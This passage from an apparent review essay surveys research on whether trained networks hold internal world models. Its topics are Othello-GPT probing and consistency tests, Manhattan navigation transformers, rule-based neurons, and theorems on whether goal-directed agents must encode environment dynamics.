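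This is less of a problem for the Othello edits, because the probes were trained only to identify the contents of squares, not which moves should follow. The test was also much harder to pass by accident than a choice between two words. Some edits probably pushed the network into unnatural states, since they aimed at boards that no legal game can reach. A hidden pathway could still account for some of the successes, but its effects would have to match the rules of Othello.

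## Do these networks hold one consistent model or many local rules?

The edits to Othello-GPT test its board state one position at a time. A network could pass every one of these tests and still treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, because its knowledge of the game might consist of many separate rules that sometimes conflict. Othello-GPT does seem to compute with local rules. Even so, the version trained on random games behaves almost exactly as if it had a single consistent model, while networks trained on narrower data do not.

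### Two tests from the theory of automata

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test consistency by checking which continuations a network accepts. They treat the world as a finite automaton, a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every state and token. In Othello, the states are positions and the tokens are moves. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of the smallest such automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

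Their compression test checks whether a network continues two sequences the same way if they reach the same state. For example, in the Othello openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5, Black plays the same two squares in opposite orders. In Li and colleagues' layout, both openings leave black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4, and White can reply only at C4 or E6. A network with a consistent model of the board should accept the same continuations after both.

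The distinction test checks whether a network distinguishes different states. The one-move openings C5 and D6 produce different boards, but White has the same three replies to each (C4, C6 and E6), so checking only the next move can't separate them. Checking the next two moves can, because C6 followed by C5 is legal after D6 but not after C5, when the C5 square is already occupied.

To score the distinction test, take two move lists $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. The boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network accepts after $s$, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above some threshold, usually 0.01. Then

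$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap(L(s_1)\setminus L(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}.$$

Recall is the share of the real differences between the two states that the network also makes. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. In the compression test, both lists lead to the same state, so there are no real differences, and a pair fails if the network accepts even one of 30 sampled continuations after one list but not after the other.

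These tests are much harder to pass than a check that the next move is legal. In one example game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A network that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full, but its recall is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, a second from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints.

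| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Linear probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe could usually recover the taxi's location from the first network's activations, but the network still predicted different continuations for two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. So a network can represent the current state accurately while its predictions still depend on the path that led there.

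Some of the low scores are weaker evidence against a consistent model than they seem. A network trained on direct routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but the distinction test counts this against its recall. The scores also depend on the probability threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.0001, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.79, while its distinction precision and recall stayed at 0.97 or above. Many of its failures may therefore involve turns whose probability was slightly above the threshold after one route and slightly below it after another. The shortest-route network's compression score was still only 0.36 at the lower threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't account for its poor result.

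The random-walk network also has faults. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, adding a false street only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. They then made a map from true routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

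This matters in practice when the networks face detours. At each step, with some probability, the experimenters replaced the network's turn with another legal one, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The shortest-route network completed 99% of its routes with no detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and less than 10% with a 10% chance. The random-walk network still completed 74% with a 75% chance.

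### Random games and human games

The two copies of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained score differently on the same tests. The last three columns show the share of games that each network completed without an illegal move when each of its moves had the stated chance of being replaced by a random legal move.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No swaps | 1% | 10% |
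|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The copy trained on random games is about as consistent as these tests can show. The championship copy fails the compression test completely. The data could explain part of this failure. The order in which strong players reach a position may help predict their next move, so even an ideal predictor of human games might make different predictions for two orders that reach the same position. But that can't explain the illegal moves after a swap. The championship copy completed all its own games legally, although Li and colleagues had found that about 5% of its top predictions were illegal in unseen human games. Its own choices probably keep it in positions where it predicts legal moves reliably.

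The random games are both more varied and far more numerous than the championship games, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The Manhattan networks provide a little more evidence. The traffic network had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the random-walk network. It was larger than the shortest-route network and learned from ten times as many routes, but was no more consistent. Variety therefore seems to matter more than size, although the random-walk network also had the most data.

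Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models available in 2024. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it passed the compression test only 21% of the time.

### Rules about particular squares

Behavioural tests can't show how a network gets its answers. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues looked inside Othello-GPT and concluded that it probably works out the board from a large number of narrow rules, which they called a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. A neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved.

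This is a good guess, because a disc on A4 often flips B4 and C4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned them. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, nothing on that row flips, and the rule may give C4 the wrong owner. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell mentions another rule from the same work: if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty. Individual rules can be wrong and contradict each other, but added together they nearly always produce the right board.

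A transformer's design makes it difficult to use the neater method of applying each move's flips to the finished board from the move before. A layer can read from earlier positions only what the layers below it have computed there. If the network finishes each board at layer 6, layer 7 is the first that can read the finished board from move 20, but the board for move 21 should already be complete by then. So the network has to work from partial results, and a rule that is usually right is a sensible way to do that.

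Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four tests of the true board and the latest move. Each path that leads to a high activation can be read as a rule. One might be "C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine", the same pattern as in the neuron that led Nanda to relative labels. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%).

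They also tested whether the network depends on these neurons. When they replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons, its predictions were much less accurate, especially when the neurons were in layers 5 and 6.

Singh and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether each neuron does the particular job its rule describes. For each square, they chose two patterns of three squares that would make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second. The table covers 48 squares and leaves out the 12 around the centre, where the results were weaker.

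| Effect on the probability of the move | Matching pattern present | Other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Large falls in a move's probability are four to ten times as common when the matching pattern is present, so the rules describe what these neurons contribute. But the average fall is only twice as large, and the move usually keeps more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also detect the pattern. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that more than half of the layer's neurons don't fit a compact rule well. They also cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole game, which their trees can't describe.

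The early local rules, such as the one about A4, help compute the board state from the list of moves, and the later ones use that state to work out which moves are legal. The decision trees succeed in the later layers because they split on whose disc is on which square. These results support the claim that Othello-GPT has a board state, and show that it computes and uses that state through many local rules.

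### Broken rules

An exact program for Othello would never give illegal moves any probability. Othello-GPT gives them a small probability that grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. We would expect this if the network used rules that each sometimes fail, but it doesn't prove that such rules are the cause.

Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and making a move that only the other player could legally make. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 accurately separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish the three kinds. The activations therefore contain information about why a move is illegal, even when someone has forced that move into the list.

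The study's other detector, which measures how far the activations shift between moves, needs no labels. If $z_t$ is the activation vector at move $t$, the step length is

$$d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert.$$

Cao and colleagues compare the length of each step with the usual length at that stage in 2,000 legal games. A move gets a high score if the steps from that move onwards are unusually short compared with those just before it. The AUROC, which is the chance that an illegal move outscores a legal one, is about 0.68, or 0.75 with the best sparse autoencoder.

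With the activations alone, the detector does best on moves that outflank nothing, with an AUROC of about 0.76, and poorly on moves to occupied squares, at about 0.60. The poor result is odd because the network's first layer computes which squares are occupied. But a legal game never repeats a square, so the network never had to learn what should follow a repeat. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about step length, which may reflect how unfamiliar the sequence is more than which rule it breaks.

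### What a network carries over to a new task

A consistent model should also be useful for tasks other than the one that produced it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by fine-tuning a trained network on a small new task and examining how it extrapolates. For Othello, the new task assigns each board a random label, 0 or 1. If the network learns in terms of boards, it should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and should usually distinguish lists that lead to different boards.

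Training on Othello didn't help the transformer treat the same board alike or distinguish different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on the first task and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When the experimenters fine-tuned another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

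This result conflicts less with the linear probe results than it may seem to. If a probe gets 99.5% of squares right and its errors are independent, about 27% of boards contain at least one mistake. Learning a random label for every board is also an unusual task. Othello-GPT's activations contain the latest move and the discs it flipped as well as the board, and fine-tuning can use any of these. The result shows that new learning doesn't build mainly on the board, which is a weaker claim than that the network doesn't represent the board.

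In the study's best-known case, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The transformer's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison network the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

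A formula search will fit something to any set of bad predictions, so the strange formulas are weak evidence that the transformer contains five laws of gravity. The task may also have required information that is hard to infer from the orbits, since the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a small planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass. Still, the transformer plainly didn't learn a concept of force that it could apply with a little further training.

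*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the token vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which is too imprecise to compute distances accurately, let alone forces.

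In a simpler setting, with one planet and a fixed sun, Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to the inputs during training. The networks' representations then depended on how many past positions they were given.

| Positions visible | $R^2$, force | $R^2$, shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

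With two positions, the network seems to compute the force and work out the next step, as Newton would. With 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, as Kepler would, which gives more accurate long-range predictions. The evidence comes from linear probes, which still predict the supposedly absent quantity with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The force also depends only on the planet's position in this setting, so it is easier to compute than in the original study. But the result is a good reason not to infer a patchwork of local rules when tests don't find the model the experimenters had in mind, because the network might have a different consistent model, such as one of ellipses rather than Newton's laws.

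### Does a patchwork count as a world model?

Mitchell thinks a bag of heuristics probably doesn't count as a world model. The success of linear probes impressed her, and she says that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She accepts that Othello-GPT's board state is causal and relevant to its task, but she expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use. If Othello-GPT relies on a bag of heuristics, she argues, it is more like Ptolemy's system of epicycles than a modern orrery. It makes mostly accurate predictions through many special cases, and it couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board. She suspects that people form more abstract models partly because they can't memorise so many special rules.

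Othello-GPT can't be tested on a 10×10 board without retraining, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. Even so, the rules found in it so far are tied to particular squares, whereas a person who understands outflanking applies one rule everywhere. What the model learned about one corner may not help it in another. It would be useful to retrain it on a larger board and see how quickly it learns the new squares.

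The main reply is that many local rules can still compute a true board state. Any fast parallel method has to check many lines and squares at once, so it would look like a collection of separate checks to someone examining it neuron by neuron. Even a short program with a single rule for outflanking makes thousands of small local checks. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Othello-GPT's rules have a compact description that nobody has found yet. The network trained on random games also passes the compression test 98% of the time, so its rules agree with one another in almost every case tested.

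Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish understanding the state of the world, which involves tracking facts as they change, from principled understanding, which involves a compact mechanism that unifies those facts. They argue that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with crude heuristics in the same network, so one should ask which mechanism handles a given task. By these definitions, there is a strong case that Othello-GPT has the first kind of understanding and a much weaker case that it has the second. They also point to networks that memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly generalise, usually while becoming simpler inside. Training can therefore sometimes replace many local rules with a more compact mechanism.

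*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a lower standard, under which a system understands a property of a domain if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their competence usually consists of locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

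Mitchell's disagreement with these philosophers is partly about the word "model". A network has a state model if its rules produce the right board and it uses that board. The probes and edits support both claims. Mitchell's further requirements concern how well the knowledge transfers, which these experiments on ordinary Othello games can't establish. Behavioural failures don't show that a network lacks the state. The network trained on shortest routes in Manhattan failed most consistency tests, but a probe could find the current location 91% of the time. The network may use the location badly, or its representation may be reliable on ordinary routes and break down on strange ones.

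### Acting in unfamiliar situations

A patchwork of local rules may do no harm on familiar inputs, where the rules have had plenty of training. But an agent changes its own situation by acting, and one odd move can take it somewhere its training data never covered. If the rules are unreliable there, its next action is more likely to be wrong and to take it even further from familiar situations. This is probably why a 10% chance of a detour ruins nearly every route for the Manhattan network trained only on shortest routes.

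Choosing between actions makes this worse, because the agent must predict the results of actions it may never take. If the training data come from competent people, bad actions are rare, and the network has had little practice predicting their results. Its predictions would then be least reliable for the mistakes it most needs to avoid. Networks trained on random games and random walks, which contain plenty of bad moves, handled detours far better.

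A high probe score on ordinary data can't rule out this kind of failure. A better test puts the network in unusual but legal situations and checks both the probe's accuracy and the network's behaviour. A warning when the network's rules stop working would also help, but the label-free detector for Othello-GPT still makes too many mistakes to provide one.

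## Does goal-directed planning require an internal world model?

Planning requires a dynamics model by definition, because a planner compares actions by their predicted results. But a system can reach a goal without planning, so whether goal-directed behaviour requires such a model is a separate question. Even if it does, the model might take a form that no probe could find. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 give good reason to think that an agent competent at many goals must have information about how its world changes, but they establish much less about what a probe would find.

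### Reaching a goal without a dynamics model

Suppose someone who knows the flat writes a table for a robot vacuum cleaner, listing one movement for each position on the floor plan, so that following the table from any position leads to the charging dock. The robot reaches the dock as reliably as a planner would, although nothing in it represents where a movement leads.

Trial and error can produce a similar policy. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to reward, without learning to predict what each action does. If only docking earns a reward, the robot could learn a policy about as good as the table.

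In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that simply act and react. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that model-free agents with a wide range of skills largely support his view. But they cite growing evidence, including the Othello study and reports of planning in trained networks, that such agents learn implicit world models.

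Both versions of the robot have only one goal. If someone asks the robot to wait in the kitchen instead, the table is useless and the trained policy needs more training. A planner would need only the new goal, because its knowledge of where movements lead would still be correct. The case for needing a model is therefore stronger for agents that can pursue many goals.

### What the regulator theorem proves

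Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, published under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", seems to cover single goals too. Richens and colleagues object that it proves far less than its title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The theorem's "model" is just this mapping from states to actions.

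Such a mapping can be constant. For example, keeping the blind closed keeps a darkroom dark in any weather, so by this standard the closed blind would be a model of the weather. The theorem gives a reason not to act at random, but it doesn't show that a good regulator can predict anything. Nayebi (2026) similarly argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires coordinating several steps.

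### Agents that accept many goals

Richens and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The full set of these probabilities is the environment's dynamics. Richens and colleagues use "world model" in the strong sense, to mean an approximation of that full set.

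The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a larger goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station. This goal has two possible sequences, each with three sub-goals. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so this goal has a depth of three.

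Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to some depth $n$, they require

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi),$$

where the maximum is over all possible policies and $\delta$ is the failure rate. With $\delta=0.2$, an agent must achieve a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible policy would achieve it 90% of the time. They assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are consistent. From these assumptions they prove that the policy determines an approximate dynamics model, and they give a procedure for extracting it.

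### Reading a probability from a bet

In this procedure, the experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. The agent's first action determines whether it bets that the door will open at most $r$ times in ten presses or more than $r$ times. It must then press the button ten times, returning to the starting state after each press. The chance of winning each bet follows from the binomial distribution.

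| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ | Chance of more than $r$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | at most 8 |

A perfect agent switches between $r=6$ and $r=7$. The procedure raises $r$ until the agent first bets on "at most $r$", calls that value $k^*$, and estimates the probability as

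$$\hat P=\frac{k^*-\tfrac12}{10}=\frac{7-0.5}{10}=0.65.$$

Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten presses can't narrow it down further. More presses can.

The estimate can be less precise for a less competent agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 still has to switch at the same place, because the worse bet at $r=6$ wins only 54% as often as the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, either bet is acceptable at both $r=6$ and $r=7$, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

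Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole dynamics model. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability $p$, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p\,(1-p)}.$$

Here $n$ is the depth of the goals. Ten presses correspond to a depth of 21, since each press adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one. For a perfect agent in the door example, the bound is 0.14. (They prove it for the simpler estimate $k^*/10$, which in this case happens to be exactly right.)

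Deeper goals can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have the same bound of 0.14 if it met that rate on goals up to depth 201. But agents can be competent without knowing much about rare outcomes. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 21 would be about 3 percentage points, three times the probability itself.

The recovered model can also leave out causes. Suppose the button sounds a buzzer and opens the door in the same step. A competent agent needs to predict that both will happen, but it doesn't need to know whether the buzzer's circuit opens the door. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that adapting to changes in the environment requires causal knowledge, so adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

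Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Under their result, model-free training could still produce a general agent, but that agent's policy would encode the dynamics of its environment.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, so the procedure seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires. But the researchers had designed the agents to learn an explicit dynamics model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure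 can recover a model that an agent already has, but not that a model-free agent would have one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless for goals of depth one, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for agents that care only about the next state. For any set of target states, a perfect agent of this kind picks the action most likely to lead there immediately. Its choices reveal which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. If pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.9 and pulling the handle opens it with probability 0.2, the agent presses the button, but it would also do so if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2.

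They prove that such a policy places no limits on any single transition probability. In the environment they use, every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Any pattern of choices is therefore consistent with any value from 0 to 1. Such an agent doesn't need a dynamics model, though it might still have one.

Longer goals are different because probabilities combine over several attempts. Comparing "at most six" with "more than six" occurrences of an outcome requires some sense of how likely that outcome is, even if only one button is useful.

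### How much a policy for one task reveals

The dock-seeking robot takes many steps but has only one goal. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much information a policy like this carries about its environment. They assume $n$ states and $m$ actions, and treat all possible dynamics as equally likely beforehand. They prove that a deterministic policy conveys exactly $n\log m$ bits about the environment if it is optimal for some non-constant reward.

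For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, which is the most such a policy could carry, since it consists of one choice among five actions in each of 20 states. But the environment's dynamics consist of 2,000 transition probabilities, and 46 bits can't specify them with any precision. A policy for a single task therefore carries information about its environment but is not a model of the dynamics.

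According to an informal explainer of the result, the intuition behind this line of work is that an agent's internal structure generates its actions, so any information in the actions must correspond to something inside the agent. This seems right, but for the robot with a table, that something is just the list of movements.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If an agent acts partly at random, its choice can be read from the opening action it is more likely to take. This works only for failure rates below one half, because an agent that picks its side of every bet by tossing a coin wins half the time. That is always at least half of the best possible success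 rate, so the agent stays within a failure rate of one half even though its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes proves a stranger result for hidden states, that a competent agent's bets still reveal the true transition probabilities even if all states look the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This works because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button ten times, and all that matters is how often the door opens when it does. The agent's only real decision is its opening bet. Cifuentes remarks that the goals in the proof don't depend on moving intelligently around the world, only on judging which event is likelier when moving at random.

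This remark also applies to the original theorem, so the link to ordinary goal-directed behaviour is looser than the title *General agents contain world models* suggests. An agent could navigate a building very well but judge poorly whether a door will open more than six times in ten. It would then fail the theorem's competence condition, so the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice to prove the result. Finding a set that resembles what real agents do would make the result considerably more persuasive.

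Cifuentes takes a step in this direction by simplifying the bets. In the original bets, the agent chooses between "at most six successes in ten tries" and "more than six", which together cover all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. In the simpler bets, it chooses between just two sequences, such as two successes in a row and five failures in a row. If the probability of success is $p$, these sequences have probabilities $p^2$ and $(1-p)^5$, and the agent's choices between many such pairs can be used to estimate $p$. The error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of the original bound.

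The result also depends on whether goals refer to true states or to observations. Cifuentes uses true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state looked the same to the agent, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no one could recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

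Nayebi therefore has the agent bet on whether a given series of actions would lead to certain observations. Yes-or-no bets aren't enough to recover the probabilities, because a perfect agent bets "yes" whether the chance is 70% or 90%. But suppose the agent can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to an 80% one, it estimates the event's chance at between 60% and 80%. Nayebi proves that enough of these choices recover the probabilities, even if the agent acts partly at random and does well only on average.

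Of these theorems, Nayebi's result about memory best fits the networks that researchers have probed. Othello-GPT, for instance, can't determine the board position from the latest move alone. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but some event has a 90% chance of following one and a 10% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way in both. Averaged over the two histories, it wins 50% of the time, which is 44% less than the 90% that was possible. An agent that does better must have a memory that differs between the two histories.

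This claim is about the agent's internals and gives a reason to expect something like a state model when a task depends on hidden facts. It doesn't imply that a linear probe can read the agent's memory. As Nayebi emphasises, the requirement also covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so the agent doesn't need to remember a difference that never affects its bets.

Goyal and Yadav approach hidden states differently in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that experimenters can restart the agent and recreate the same history, which lets them query it repeatedly from the same point. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of how its observations change. Recreating the history only approximately adds a small error.

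### Agents that are competent only in places

Real agents do well on some goals and badly on others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is partly unavoidable for suboptimal, deterministic agents that choose actions using only the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. It may still meet the competence condition up to a fixed depth, so this doesn't refute the original theorem. But for these agents, one can't get an ever more accurate model by using ever deeper goals while keeping the failure rate fixed.

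Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. The agent chooses between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. In the door example, seven openings in ten are likelier than six (26.7% against 20.0%) and also likelier than eight (23.4%). The agent therefore first prefers the smaller number at $r=7$, and the estimate is

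$$\hat P=\frac{7+0.5}{10+1}\approx 0.68.$$

The error bound has one part that shrinks as $1/n$ and another that grows with the failure rate on these goals, and failures on other goals don't affect it. Lu and colleagues report that, for transitions that don't pass the test, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ non-trivially from the real dynamics.

The test requires the true transition probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment that the examiners already understand. Still, it seems more realistic to expect a model's accuracy to vary from place to place than to be equal everywhere. Uneven accuracy also fits the results from the Manhattan networks that did well on direct routes and failed after detours.

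### Recoverable from the policy, but not necessarily stored

Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model if someone could work out the model from the agent's policy. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

Even a table can contain a world model in this sense. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table could list the right bet for each of the 2,000 transitions at each of ten thresholds, using 20,000 entries. About 400 more would give the routes between states. An agent that only looked up entries would win its bets as often as possible, and the procedure would recover all the dynamics to within the error bound, even though no entry represents where an action leads. Whoever wrote the table would have needed to know the dynamics. The theorem establishes that this knowledge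 must enter the agent somehow, through its designer or through training.

A real network probably couldn't store a table for every possible goal, because by Cifuentes's count the number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially with the depth. A network competent at all of them would presumably need something more compact, and the obvious candidate is a reusable dynamics model. This limit on storage is a good reason to look for one, but it isn't part of the proof.

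Richens and colleagues also infer that a capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because the policy is a function of the activations. This inference needs some care, because a probe reads the activations for one input at a time, whereas their procedure combines the agent's choices on thousands of inputs. The network could work out each bet with separate weights and never have the whole model in its activations at once. It might not even represent the probability 0.7 anywhere, only whether "at most seven" is the better bet. A probe's failure to find transition probabilities would therefore not contradict the theorem.

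Conversely, an agent might have an accurate dynamics model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe might then find the model even though the agent's choices don't reveal it. Their procedure estimates the true dynamics, not the agent's model of them. It would recover the agent's model if we assumed that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, but this assumes from the start that the agent has one.

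The procedure avoids one of the main problems with probing, which is that a trained probe could compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. It uses no trained probe, and requires no labelled examples or access to activations. Richens and colleagues also suspect that interventions are circular, because expecting an agent to behave consistently after an edit already assumes that it has a causal model. This objection seems weak for Othello-GPT, because Li and colleagues measured how often the network's moves fit the edited board rather than assuming that they would.

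Most of the probes in this literature find models of state, such as the contents of a board, while the theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns models of dynamics. Their agent sees the true state at every step, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that it would reconstruct that state. The theorem also does not apply to Othello-GPT, which receives no goal as an input.

### The goal has to come first

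To interpret a bet, the experimenter must already know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose an agent judged probabilities just as well but wanted to lose its bets. In the door example, it would choose "at most 1" as soon as that bet was offered, because it almost never wins. The procedure would then return an estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.65.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two other kinds of inference that involve a policy, a goal and a model of the environment.

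| Method | What one needs | What one gets |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | model and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | model and policy | goal |
| Richens and colleagues' procedure | goal and policy | model |

In each case, one needs two of the three to get the third. A model alone doesn't determine a goal. An accurate model of where each movement leads would be as useful to a robot whose goal is to avoid its dock as to one whose goal is to reach it.

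A policy alone isn't enough to show that an agent has a world model either. In 1954, Leonard Savage published a proof that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, we can describe the agent as maximising some utility function, given some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that such a description may fit even a policy that picks every action at random, which requires no knowledge of the environment. The beliefs and utilities would then describe the behaviour without explaining how the agent produced it.

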